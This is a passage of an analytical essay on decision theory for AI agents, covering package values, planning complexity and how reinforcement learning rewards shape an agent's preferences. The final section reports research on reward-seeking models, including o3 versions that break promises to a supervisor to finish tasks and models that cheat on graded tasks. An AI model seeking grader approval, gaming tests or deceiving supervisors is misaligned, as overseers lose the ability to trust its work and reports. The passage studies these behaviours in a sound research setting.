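The author replied that the two agents choose differently when bets add to wealth instead of multiplying it. Suppose an agent has $100 and an even chance of gaining $60 or losing $40. The average outcome is $110, so an agent following ergodicity economics, which uses the average for additive bets, accepts. An agent maximizing the expected logarithm of its wealth declines, since the geometric mean of $160 and $60 is only about $98. Suppose also that the agent will face this bet in one branch and something else in another. On the author's view, whether it should accept depends on whether the process as a whole is additive or multiplicative, and therefore on the other branch, which would be a real violation of independence. The commenter was not convinced that the difference favours the growth-rate agent, because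 the two agents choose nearly alike over many small additive bets, and an agent that ignores risk can ruin itself with large ones.

Even if one grants the violation, the agent faces the original difficulty again once the other branch drops out. If it applies its rule to what is left, it may change its mind, and a trader who foresaw this could charge it money. If it sticks to its earlier choice, it needs the same justification as the agent that refuses a sure million, and the appeal to growth adds nothing to the justifications McClennen, Machina and Garrabrant had already offered.

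## The cost of computing the value of whole plans

A resolute agent has to find the best whole plan before it starts, and an updateless agent may have to work it out again at every step. This was easy with Gustafsson's trader, who left the agent only three plans to compare. Most tasks allow far more, so an agent might give up its package values because they take too long to compute. The strength of that pressure depends on how much of the rest of the plan each decision has to take into account.

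### Planning backwards

The usual shortcut comes from Richard Bellman, a mathematician who worked on multi-step decision problems in the 1950s. His principle of optimality states that the later steps of the best plan must themselves be the best plan for the situation the first steps lead to. A planner can therefore start with the last step and work backward.

Suppose a task has 10 steps. At each step the agent is in one of 10 states and has 2 actions, and the value of a course of events is the sum of the rewards along the way. At step 10, the planner compares the two actions in every state and writes down the value of the better one. At step 9, it scores each action by its immediate reward plus the average of the values it has just written down, weighted by the chance of reaching each state. It continues like this back to step 1. In symbols, the value of being in state *s* at step *t* is

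Vₜ(*s*) = maxₐ [ R(*s*, *a*) + Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × Vₜ₊₁(*s′*) ]

where R is the immediate reward for action *a* and P is the chance that it leads to state *s′*. The whole job takes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 action evaluations, although there are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign actions to the 100 combinations of step and state.

Two features of the agent's values make this possible. First, rewards add up, so what the agent has already collected doesn't affect which action is best now. Second, a better continuation in one chance branch makes the whole plan better, whatever the other branches hold. The first is a form of the package principle, and the second follows from independence. *Identifying subtree perfectness in decision trees* (2012) studies a closely related property, which holds when the solution to a large tree gives the same answer for one part of it as solving that part alone. Expected utility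 has this property except in special cases where whole strategies tie.

Comparing plans one by one is infeasible even for small problems. Suppose an agent faces 10 two-way choices, each followed by a coin toss. A plan has to state what the agent will do after every sequence of tosses it might have seen, so there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 decision points and 2¹⁰²³ plans, a number with 308 digits. Faster hardware barely helps, because doubling its speed lets it handle only one more decision point in the same time.

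But an agent that values packages across time doesn't have to compare plans this way. Suppose it has a separate utility for each of the 4¹⁰ (about a million) complete histories of choices and tosses, with no pattern in the utilities. It can still work backwards through the full tree, averaging at each toss and taking the better action at each choice, because it is an expected-utility maximizer over whole histories. That takes about 700,000 evaluations, far more than 200 but easy for a computer. Longer tasks are harder because each extra step makes the tree four times as large.

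### Adding the past to the state

Usually only part of the past matters, and the planner can treat that part as an extra feature of the current state. The database agent needs to track whether it has copied the records, which doubles the number of states. Suppose instead that every step adds a whole number between −5 and 5, and a plan's value isn't simply the final total but depends, for example, on whether that total reaches a target. The running total has 101 possible levels, so the planner needs 10 × 101 = 1,010 states at each step, and the 200 evaluations become 20,200.

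| The agent's value depends on | The planner keeps track of | Action evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of the rewards | The current state | 200 |
| Whether an earlier step was done | The state and a yes or no | 400 |
| A running total with 101 levels | The state and the total | 20,200 |
| Anything in the history | All earlier states and actions | About 1 trillion |

The last row assumes that the agent starts in a known state and that either action can lead to any of the ten states.

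Some package values have short summaries, such as those that depend on a count, a remaining budget, or the agent's progress through a fixed sequence. For preferences that extend over time, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends reward machines, which summarize the agent's progress in a few internal states. A value has no short summary if it depends on how every step fits with every other step, as in writing a long report where each paragraph must agree with all the others.

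Even a running total can be a bad summary if it can take too many values. Steps worth 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 can produce 1,024 different totals, and each further step in this sequence doubles that number.

### Values that depend on other branches

For a package value across chance, a record of the agent's own past may not be enough, because the value of this branch depends on what would have happened in others. The standard example in finance is an investor who wants a high average return and a low variance. The variance of a total W is

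Var(W) = E[W²] − (E[W])²

and the second term squares an average taken over every branch. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that Bellman's principle fails here, with odd results. An agent that has been unexpectedly lucky early on may deliberately seek losses later, to bring its total back toward what it would have had in the other branches.

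In a Markov decision process, such as the 10-step task above, the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Mannor and Tsitsiklis ask whether, in such a process with a fixed number of steps, some policy has a mean total of at least λ and a variance of at most *v*. They prove that this question is NP-hard if the policy may use the running total or the whole history, whether or not it may also randomize. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for a huge class of problems, many of which have no known fast method. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the problem's description. For policies that use only the time and the current state, the question is NP-hard even when all the numbers involved are small.

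Their proof for the first case shows where the difficulty comes from. A coin toss either ends the task with a total of zero or sends the agent through a series of stations, where it chooses to gain or lose a given amount at each one. To have no variance, the agent must finish the series with exactly zero, to match the other branch. It can do this only if the amounts split into two groups with equal sums. With 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, for example, it can gain the 6 and the 10 and lose the rest. When there are hundreds of very long numbers, nobody knows a fast method that always finds such a split if one exists.

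This result concerns worst cases, and Mannor and Tsitsiklis also give an algorithm that approximates the best trade-off between mean and variance. E[W²] and E[W] are each ordinary averages, so a planner that tracks the running total can handle them together. The algorithm's running time grows polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps, the largest reward and the accuracy required. In the earlier example, with rewards between −5 and 5, the running total has 101 levels. Exact optimization is harder. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) described the finite-horizon problem as still lacking an efficient approach, then proposed an algorithm.

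Rank-dependent utility, a well-known rival to expected utility theory, raises a similar problem. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and values a gamble at

u(*x*₁) + Σ φ(P(at least *x*ᵢ)) × [u(*x*ᵢ) − u(*x*ᵢ₋₁)]

where the sum starts at the second-worst outcome and φ is a function that distorts probabilities. If φ(*p*) = *p*, this is expected utility. For other choices of φ, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among everything else that might have happened. Finding the best strategy in a decision tree is then NP-hard in general, even if the whole tree is already written out, whereas an expected-utility maximizer needs only one backward pass through the same tree.

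*Computing rank dependent utility in graphical models for sequential decision problems* shows that if the agent is risk-seeking and may randomize between strategies, the problem reduces to a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. In the general case, the paper uses a branch-and-bound search, which discards groups of strategies once it can show that none of them is the best. Gilbert and Spanjaard (2017), in *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility*, studied another generalization of expected utility and found that finding the best plan is NP-hard if the plan must be deterministic but takes only polynomial time if it may be random. They also found that weighted expected utility, a model that violates independence, is tractable either way.

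The agent with the 11% chance of B is another easy case. It values a plan at the V that equals the plan's average utility minus the average shortfall below V. Suppose it guesses that the best plan has V = 0.06. It can then give each outcome a fixed score equal to its utility minus any shortfall below 0.06. A million dollars scores 1, $5 million scores 1.15, and nothing scores −0.06. Because these scores are fixed, the agent can plan backward again. At the moment of the swap, A scores 1 and B scores (10/11 × 1.15) − (1/11 × 0.06) = 1.04, so the agent keeps B. From the start, this plan scores 0.10 × 1.15 − 0.90 × 0.06 = 0.061, which is above 0.06, so the guess was too low. A few more guesses lead to 0.0605, the value of the resolute plan.

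Each guess requires one backward pass, and 20 guesses are enough to find V to within a millionth of its starting range. In the 10-step task, this takes 4,000 evaluations instead of 200 if the prize depends only on where the agent ends up. The resolute agent therefore never has to list whole plans, because it can choose step by step as long as it carries one number from the start.

The trick works because this agent satisfies betweenness. A rank-dependent agent with φ(*p*) = r(*p*) would agree with it about every gamble that pays one prize or nothing, but would generally disagree about gambles with several prizes. The trick would not work for the rank-dependent agent, so two agents that choose alike in simple tests can have very different computing problems.

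An agent can plan efficiently without maximizing expected utility. *On the Complexity of Decision Making in Possibilistic Decision Trees* (2012) explains that dynamic programming works for any criterion with a monotonicity property, which roughly means that improving one part of a gamble never makes the whole worse. An agent that judges every gamble by its worst possible outcome can plan backwards with as little computation as an expected-utility maximizer, but it violates continuity because it won't accept any chance of a terrible outcome, however small. Limits on computation favour values that a planner can break into parts, and expected utility is only one way of having such values.

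### Expected utility is expensive too

All these comparisons assume an explicit tree or list of states. Real agents usually start from a compact description that implies far more states than anyone could list. If the state consists of 50 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10¹⁵ possible states, and backward planning is impractical for an expected-utility maximizer too. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, calls this a serious drawback of modeling agents as utility maximizers, since the model assumes that they can update their beliefs exactly and optimize over an exponentially large set of possible futures.

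The computational problem remains even if the agent only has to behave as if it maximized expected utility, according to van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014) in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*. Their subject is human psychology, and they offer no separate proof about expected utility. They quote the psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, who accept that decision theory is typically intractable for complex problems but think this doesn't matter if people merely act as if they did the calculations. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that intractability is a property of the relation between inputs and outputs. If no fast algorithm can produce the right output for every input, then no unconscious process or neural network can do so quickly either.

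They also consider whether evolution or learning might have done the computation in advance. For AI, the equivalent would be a long training run that leaves the finished model little to compute. This could work for a limited set of familiar situations, but a general agent meets an unlimited number of new ones, and nobody can store answers to all of them beforehand. Approximation doesn't always help, because for some problems even finding a roughly correct answer is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues favour restricting the inputs, since a problem that is intractable in general may be easy for the cases an agent normally meets.

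Bales draws on this article and on *Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2018) to argue that satisfying the axioms takes significant computation. But Bales doesn't consider this decisive, since an agent can use a coarser description of the world, approximate, or behave like an expected-utility maximizer only in common situations. An agent with package values can do all of these things too. Because expected utility is itself intractable, giving up a package value doesn't guarantee an easy problem. The agent with package values can still face a harder one, however, because a value that depends on several branches jointly can remain hard to compute even after the agent has simplified the world enough to write out a tree.

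### When computing limits favour separate values

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, proves a more specific result about what limited computing does to preferences. A decision-maker chooses among bundles of random quantities, for example the incomes from *n* assets. Camara calls the choices tractable if a computer could make them in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Suppose the choices are tractable, maximize expected utility and treat the assets as interchangeable. Then, unless P = NP, the utility function must have the form

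u(*x*) = u₁(*x*₁) + u₂(*x*₂) + … + uₙ(*x*ₙ)

Such an agent can choose each asset without looking at the others, which economists call narrow choice bracketing. If it cares only about its total income, it has to be risk-neutral. This is compatible with the 20,200 evaluations that were enough for a running total, because that planner sees its total before each choice. Camara's decision-maker chooses all the assets before any of them has paid out, so a single number can't sum up what it holds so far.

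If the assets or goods are not interchangeable, some interaction is possible. Camara's example is a consumer choosing a home, sunscreen and winter coats. The need for sunscreen and coats depends on the climate, but the consumer can work out what to buy for each location separately and then choose the location. Camara shows that, under a stronger conjecture about computation, tractable expected-utility maximization requires a utility function of roughly this kind, with limited interactions between decisions.

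So far, this supports the view that computing limits push agents toward valuing parts separately, but only by simplifying the utility function of an agent that already satisfies the axioms.

But Camara also considers a decision-maker whose objective doesn't break up neatly and can't be optimized in reasonable time. For many such objectives, no tractable method that satisfies the expected utility axioms can guarantee any positive fraction of the best achievable result. Other tractable methods can guarantee a substantial fraction, such as half or two-thirds, but their choices violate the axioms. Some are greedy algorithms, which build up a solution by taking whatever looks best at each stage; their choices violate continuity. Others choose partly at random.

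An agent may therefore do better by its original objective if it breaks the axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* uses this result to argue that maximizing expected utility is not always a sensible use of limited resources. The guarantees cover the worst menus the agent could face, and an agent that meets only easy menus might satisfy the axioms without giving up much. But if computing limits are a reason to expect separate values, they can also be a reason to violate the axioms.

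### Many independent bets

An agent can sometimes plan with little computation, without changing its values, because a simple rule gives nearly the right answer. In *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, Armstrong shows that this happens when the agent faces many independent bets. He fixes a utility function in advance and replaces independence with two assumptions: the agent doesn't love risk for its own sake, and it values a package at close to its average when the results fall in a narrow enough band. If *n* independent bets each have a mean of at least β and a standard deviation below K, their total has a mean of at least *n*β and a standard deviation below K√*n*. For large *n*, the spread is therefore small relative to the mean. An agent that refused more than a small share of the expected gain would end up with something worse than the whole package, so it must accept bets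 that provide nearly all of that gain.

A bet with a mean payoff of 1 and a standard deviation of 10 is very risky on its own, since its standard deviation is ten times its mean. The total payoff of 10,000 independent bets like this has a mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 10 × √10,000 = 1,000, which is only a tenth of the mean.

Suppose the disappointment-averse agent from the example faces these bets, its utility is the total, and the results follow a bell curve. It then values a gamble at the mean minus about 0.276 standard deviations. The agent refuses a single bet, which is worth 1 − 2.76 = −1.76, but accepts all 10,000 together, which are worth about 10,000 − 276 = 9,724. There are 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible selections of bets, but the agent doesn't need to search them. It can take every bet with a positive mean, as an expected-utility maximizer would, and the deduction for its dislike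 of disappointment is less than 3% of the expected total.

The argument holds only if the bets are independent. If every pair has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of the total rises from 1,000 to about 10,050, as large as the mean. Adding more bets no longer helps, because the standard deviation never falls below the mean. If all the bets win or lose together, the standard deviation is 100,000 and the agent values the package at −17,600. This matters for AI systems that run as many copies of one model, since the copies may make the same mistake at the same time.

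Bets that compound are another exception. Suppose an investor stakes everything, for 100 rounds, on the earlier bet that gains 50% or loses 40%. Average wealth grows by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, but an investor with equal numbers of wins and losses ends up with 0.9⁵⁰ of the original wealth, about half of one percent. The standard deviation is about 4,600 times the mean, so the results do not fall within a narrow band. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the rounds add up again, and Armstrong's argument then supports accepting bets that raise the average logarithm, which this one does not. The utility function therefore has to be fixed beforehand.

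Readers of Armstrong's post disagreed about what it implied for money pumps. One argued that people who show the Allais pattern would switch to expected utility if they expected many lottery tickets. Another answered that a money pump passes the same ticket back and forth without playing it, so nothing averages out. The second reader is right about the pump, and outcomes also don't average out for a rare decision that is much larger than all the others. An agent can therefore look like an expected-utility maximizer in its daily work and still behave very differently when a single choice matters a great deal.

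### A simpler value or a shorter search

An agent that can't find the best plan for its package value can replace the value with an easier one, or it can keep the value and examine fewer plans. The hardness results don't rule out the second option, because they are about finding the best plan, and scoring a given plan is often easy. In the coin-toss problem, a plan has 1,024 possible outcomes, so a planner can list them with their probabilities and calculate the variance or the rank-dependent utility. Scoring 1,000 candidate plans would mean listing about a million outcomes, while a full search would cover 2¹⁰²³ plans. A language model could work this way by drafting several plans and comparing them as wholes. It might miss the best plan, but its choice would still reflect the package value. An agent that sees only its own part of a divided plan couldn't do this, because it can't compare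 whole plans.

An agent can also set out to find something other than the best plan. In *Sequential Decision Making with Rank Dependent Utility*, Jeantet, Perny and Spanjaard treat maximizing a strategy's value at the start and minimizing the temptation to abandon it later as conflicting objectives, and look for strategies that do reasonably well on both. This compromise changes how the agent plans, but the agent still values gambles by rank-dependent utility.

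It is not always clear whether an agent is approximating a value or has a different one. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if an agent always follows a heuristic, the correct description of its behaviour is the function the heuristic computes, not the intractable function it was supposed to approximate. This rule works well for predicting the agent under fixed conditions, but the two descriptions make different predictions when conditions change. For example, the disappointment-averse agent that accepts 10,000 bets should refuse a single bet if it still dislikes disappointment. If it accepts, either its values have changed or it is applying its rule out of habit. Giving it a smaller problem or more time to think would help to tell which.

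The computation needed to value whole plans affects an agent's values most clearly before the agent exists, when developers choose its objective. Adding up rewards step by step makes planning easier, and many learning methods use Bellman's equation to update their estimates. A developer who wants to use those methods may choose an additive reward even if the task calls for a package value. The resulting agent doesn't value packages in the first place, unless the developer includes the relevant history in the state or training produces a package value in some other way.

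## What reinforcement learning rewards

Levine notes that reinforcement learning is the dominant technique for training AI agents. The agent acts, a program or a person scores its behavior with a number called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to do more of whatever scored well. Most algorithms add rewards up over time, which works against package values across time, and average them over many attempts, which works against package values across chance. A developer can get around both effects, and an agent may also come out of training with preferences that its reward never described.

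### Returns, value functions and policy gradients

Training runs in episodes, each of which is one bounded run of a task. The agent's return is the total reward it collects in an episode, often with later rewards discounted. If the rewards are *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, the return is

G = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, this is a plain sum.

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and a value function gives the agent's average return from each state if it follows that policy. Some algorithms learn a value function by Bellman's principle. After every step, they move the estimate for the state the agent just left toward the reward it received plus γ times the estimate for the state it reached.

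Language models usually learn by policy gradients instead. The policy π gives a probability to every possible response *a* to a prompt *x*. The algorithm samples some responses and changes the model's parameters in the direction

∇J = E[G × ∇ log π(*a* | *x*)]

where J is the average return. The last factor is the change that would make the response more likely, so responses with high returns have the most influence. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used version, the model writes several responses to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each response's reward with the others in its group.

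### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, proposed that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) ask what preferences must be like for this to be true. They consider preferences over histories (sequences of observations and actions) and over gambles between histories.

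The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already guarantee a utility *u* for every history. One can derive rewards from *u* by setting each step's reward to the amount by which that step changed the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. For the database agent, which has to copy records before switching the software over, the reward for switching would be 10 if it had copied the records and −5 if it had not.

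Such a reward may require a complete memory of the past. Reinforcement learning normally uses a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, and for this Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, Temporal γ-Indifference. Let *t* be a single step, and let A and B be two ways the history might continue. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

*u*(*t*, then A) − *u*(*t*, then B) = γ(*t*) × [*u*(A) − *u*(B)]

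where γ(*t*) lies between 0 and 1. A first step may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't enlarge or reverse it. Suppose *t* is copying the records, A is switching and B is stopping. The left side is 10 − 0 = 10 and the bracket is −5 − 0 = −5, so γ(*t*) would have to be −2, which the axiom forbids. If the agent's observations show whether the records have been copied, however, switching with copies and switching without them count as different steps, and the conflict disappears.

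*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) reaches a similar result from an axiom called memorylessness, which requires that how the agent reached a state never affects how it compares futures from there. Together with the usual four axioms, memorylessness gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier on everything that follows. Bowling and colleagues prove that their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ is allowed to exceed 1.

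An agent that satisfies memorylessness can still value packages across time. Suppose its first step either earns 1 and halves what follows, or earns 0 and doubles what follows, and its second step earns either 3 or 2. Taking the option that is better on its own at each step gives 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5, while taking the worse option both times gives 0 + 2 × 2 = 4. To rule this out and get a plain sum of rewards, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh need a stronger axiom, additivity. Under additivity, if the opening history in one branch of two gambles is changed in the same way for both, the agent's preference between the gambles stays the same, even if their other branches differ. The agent can therefore optimize each part of a history separately, which comes close to the package principle.

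| Added to the usual four axioms | Reward that can express the preferences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | A reward that may depend on the whole history |
| Memorylessness | A reward for each step and a positive multiplier on the future |
| Temporal γ-Indifference | The same, with a multiplier of at most 1 |
| Additivity | A plain sum of step rewards |

Every row assumes independence, so none of these rewards can express a package value across chance, however much of the past the reward takes into account. Some goals that developers care about require such a value. Suppose a company wants an agent to earn as much as it can while causing at most one complaint a day on average. Plan A earns 5 and causes one complaint, plan B earns 10 and causes two, and plan C earns nothing and causes none. The company prefers A to B because B breaks the limit. But it prefers an even chance of B or C to an even chance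 of A or C, because both are within the limit and the first earns 5 on average while the second earns 2.5. Bowling and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that constraints on averages can violate independence and continuity.

Bowling and colleagues also discuss an agent that dislikes variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. Always adding 1 gives a mean total of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, whereas adding the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. If the penalty is more than twice the variance, the second policy is better, but an agent that can't remember the first number can't follow it. They fix this by adding the missing information to the state. An ordinary reward can then teach the policy, for instance by giving 1 whenever the total is 1. But that reward would not express the agent's attitude to gambles in general,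 because a variance penalty also violates independence.

### Adding and averaging

The bias against package values across time comes from rewarding steps separately. A developer who rewards copying and switching without checking their order may get an agent that switches first and breaks the software. Language model training often avoids this by giving a single reward at the end of the episode, for example after running tests on a finished program. A grader that sees the finished job can give 10 for a working database and −5 for a broken one. But a single reward at the end of a long task doesn't show which steps helped, which tempts developers to go back to rewarding steps separately. An overseer can restore some of the package value by rating each step for its place in the whole plan, as in the training method MONA.

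The other bias remains even with a single final reward. The agent described earlier prefers A, a sure $1 million, to B, a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the reward for each prize equals the agent's utility for it (1 for $1 million and 1.15 for $5 million), training favours B, because B earns 1.045 on average and A earns 1.

Suppose the policy picks B with probability *q*, and training adjusts the log-odds of picking B. The policy gradient is then

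*q*(1 − *q*) × (average reward for B − average reward for A)

At *q* = ½, the gradient is ¼ × 0.045, or about 0.011. If the choice counts only when an 11% event occurs, the averages are 0.115 and 0.110, and the gradient falls to about 0.00125. The 89% chance that the choice makes no difference weakens the push toward B by 89% but can't reverse it. Training on average reward therefore favors the same option in both cases, as the independence axiom requires.

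Changing the reward for the $5 million prize doesn't help, because no single value produces both preferences. Suppose the prize earns a reward of *x*. The agent learns to prefer A to B only if 10/11 × *x* is below 1, so *x* must be below 1.1. It learns to prefer an 11% chance of B to an 11% chance of A only if 0.10 × *x* is above 0.11, so *x* must be above 1.1.

### Rewards that depend on the choice situation

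The contradiction arises only if $5 million earns the same reward in both choices, which reinforcement learning doesn't require. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that any policy with a definite action for each state becomes optimal if the reward is +1 for that action and −1 for any other. A grader could reward the agent for choosing A in the first choice and the 11% chance of B in the second. But the developer would need to know the right answer in every situation, and the agent might learn a list of answers instead of a preference.

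A more general scheme is possible for this agent because its value formula contains a penalty for disappointment. The grader pays 1 for $1 million and 1.15 for $5 million, and charges the agent whenever it ends up with nothing. The charge equals the value of the best plan that was available at the start, which is 1 when a sure million is on offer and 0.0605 when the agent starts with an 11% chance of B. The average rewards are then

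- A: 1
- B: 1.045 − (1/11 × 1) = 0.955
- an 11% chance of A: 0.110 − (0.89 × 0.0605) = 0.056
- an 11% chance of B: 0.115 − (0.90 × 0.0605) = 0.061

Ordinary averaging now favours both of the agent's preferences. It can also teach resolute choice. If every episode starts before the 11% event and the charge stays at 0.0605 throughout, the agent earns more by refusing to swap B for A. The agent must be able to distinguish this swap from the same choice offered at the start of an episode, because the better option is different in each case.

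An agent trained this way maximizes an expected reward in which "nothing" and "nothing, when I could have had a certain million" are different outcomes. If outcomes are only sums of money, no utility function describes the agent's choices. Distinguishing the two outcomes is not an empty redescription here, because the grader's rule fixes in advance which outcomes count as different.

### Training absolute constraints

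*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes punishing an agent for the risks it takes, even when nothing goes wrong, to train AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts no matter how much value they would produce. In Barrington's model, each act has one score for how well it respects the agent's duties and another for its value. The agent compares expected duty scores first and uses expected value only to break ties. Taken literally, this would forbid driving to the shops, which carries a tiny risk of killing someone. Barrington therefore rounds the expected duty scores so that small enough risks count as zero.

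The rounding violates the sure-thing principle, which is closely related to independence and says that an act is better overall if it is better whether or not some event occurs. Barrington imagines Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. He is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger will kill Amber but prevent many other deaths. Otherwise, it will only frighten her. Ronnie's 1% risk of killing rounds to zero, so he should pull the trigger to save the others. Yet he should refuse if he knows the bullet is in the first chamber, and also if he knows it isn't. If Ronnie foresees this, he may give something up to avoid finding out where the bullet is.

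To train such a constraint, Barrington suggests a reward that reflects the risk as well as the result. If a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient, the trainer punishes the system for prescribing it "even when it works". Alternatively, the developer can separately train one module to find acts that earn a high reward and another to veto acts that carry too much risk of violating a duty.

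Barrington uses these designs to answer the argument that advanced systems will learn to maximize expected value. That argument assumes a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes. Under a reward that punishes risk, the system gets the most reward by respecting the constraint, even in situations designed as money pumps. In the two-module design, the first module learns to predict the veto and stops assigning value to forbidden acts.

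This is a good reply to the claim that reinforcement learning inevitably erodes constraints. But it depends on the trainer's ability to measure risk, and Barrington notes that the system may have to learn the relevant probabilities before it can learn to avoid risks. A module that maximizes reward subject to a veto can also get more reward by finding harmful acts that the vetoing module fails to recognize. An agent could also divide one forbidden risk into many small ones, each of which rounds to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once the agent has taken some risk, but the agent's choices then depend on its past, which violates decision-tree separability.

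### Rewards for groups of attempts

Averaging favours independence only if each attempt earns its own reward. Suppose a grader runs the agent twice on the same problem, with independent luck, and pays the average of the two results minus a quarter of the gap between them. If the agent makes the same choice both times, the expected rewards are

- A: 1
- B: 1.045 − 0.048 = 0.998
- an 11% chance of A: 0.110 − 0.049 = 0.061
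- an 11% chance of B: 0.115 − 0.052 = 0.063

The reward favours both of the agent's preferences, even though the prizes have the same values throughout and grading doesn't require information about the other options on offer. If the outcomes are pairs of results, this is still expected-utility maximization. But a deployed agent makes its choices one at a time, and those choices violate independence.

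The result of training also depends on where the agent starts. If the agent chooses A in one attempt and B in the other, the pair earns 0.966, less than if it chose the same option both times. If it starts out picking B more than about 52% of the time in the first choice, training will push it further toward B, even though always choosing A would earn slightly more.

Other group rewards have different effects. In tasks such as writing a program, the user may need only one of several attempts to succeed, so a developer might reward the best one, which encourages risk. Suppose $5 million is worth 1.05. A plain average then favours the safer option, A, both in a direct choice between A and B and in a choice between an 11% chance of each. Rewarding the best of two attempts favours B in the direct choice, by 1.04 to 1, but favours the 11% chance of A over the 11% chance of B, by 0.208 to 0.200.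 This also violates independence, in the opposite direction from the running example. DReST, a method intended to keep agents from caring how long an episode lasts, also makes the reward for one episode depend on others.

Even standard GRPO doesn't always favour the option with the higher average reward. It usually subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of two, the better response then gets +1 and the worse one −1, however small the gap. With $5 million still worth 1.05, B earns 0.955 on average, less than A, but it beats A in ten pairs out of eleven, so the updates favour B. The same happens in a group of eight with four responses of each kind. In very large groups, the standard deviation barely varies from one group to the next, so dividing by it changes only the size of the updates. In small groups, the rule can reward cyclic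 preferences, because there are sets of three dice in which each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first.

### Whether training instils what it rewards

An agent may learn something other than the preference its reward was meant to teach. Levine notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often don't adopt the reward function as their own utility function, especially if conditions change after training. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead.

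Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can spread a trait that nobody rewards. Let *s* measure how strongly a response shows the trait, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the update doesn't change how a given response scores on the trait, the average level of the trait changes by

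Cov(ω, *s*)

where the covariance is taken over the model's responses before the update. Biologists use the same equation for natural selection. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in the responses that training reinforces, whether or not it helped to earn the reward.

To test this, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint about the answer. The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in later tests. A package value could spread the same way if it happened to accompany good answers. If it did not affect which responses training reinforced, the covariance would be zero and the package value would stay as common as before.

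How a model behaves before reinforcement learning may therefore matter a great deal. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours a model learned in pretraining, when it learns to predict large amounts of text. Much of that text comes from people, many of whom show the Allais pattern.

A model might also learn to care about the grader's judgment itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that shares the developer's aims behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty.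 The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke a promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose during training.

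A reward-seeker could learn the right choices from a reward that penalizes disappointment without acquiring a package value. It would choose A over B as long as it believed the grader applied this penalty, and might switch to B if it came to believe the grader used plain averages. More training on the same choices wouldn't fix this, since the reward-seeker already gets the maximum reward. But reward-seeking doesn't make an agent an expected-utility maximizer either. Højmark and colleagues measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards, not how it weighs a chance of reward against a certain one. A reward-seeker could be as averse to disappointment about reward as the agent in the example is about money.

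Reinforcement learning doesn't always produce this result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate the finding on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, that did not find the effect. Recent commercial models also cheat less on graded tasks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that in 25 scenarios designed by the startup Gray Swan, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1% of the time. These low rates are good news about the models' behaviour, but a reward-seeker that expected graders to punish cheating would also rarely cheat.

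The variety of training tasks may matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking that is very rare at first can still take over if training is diverse enough.

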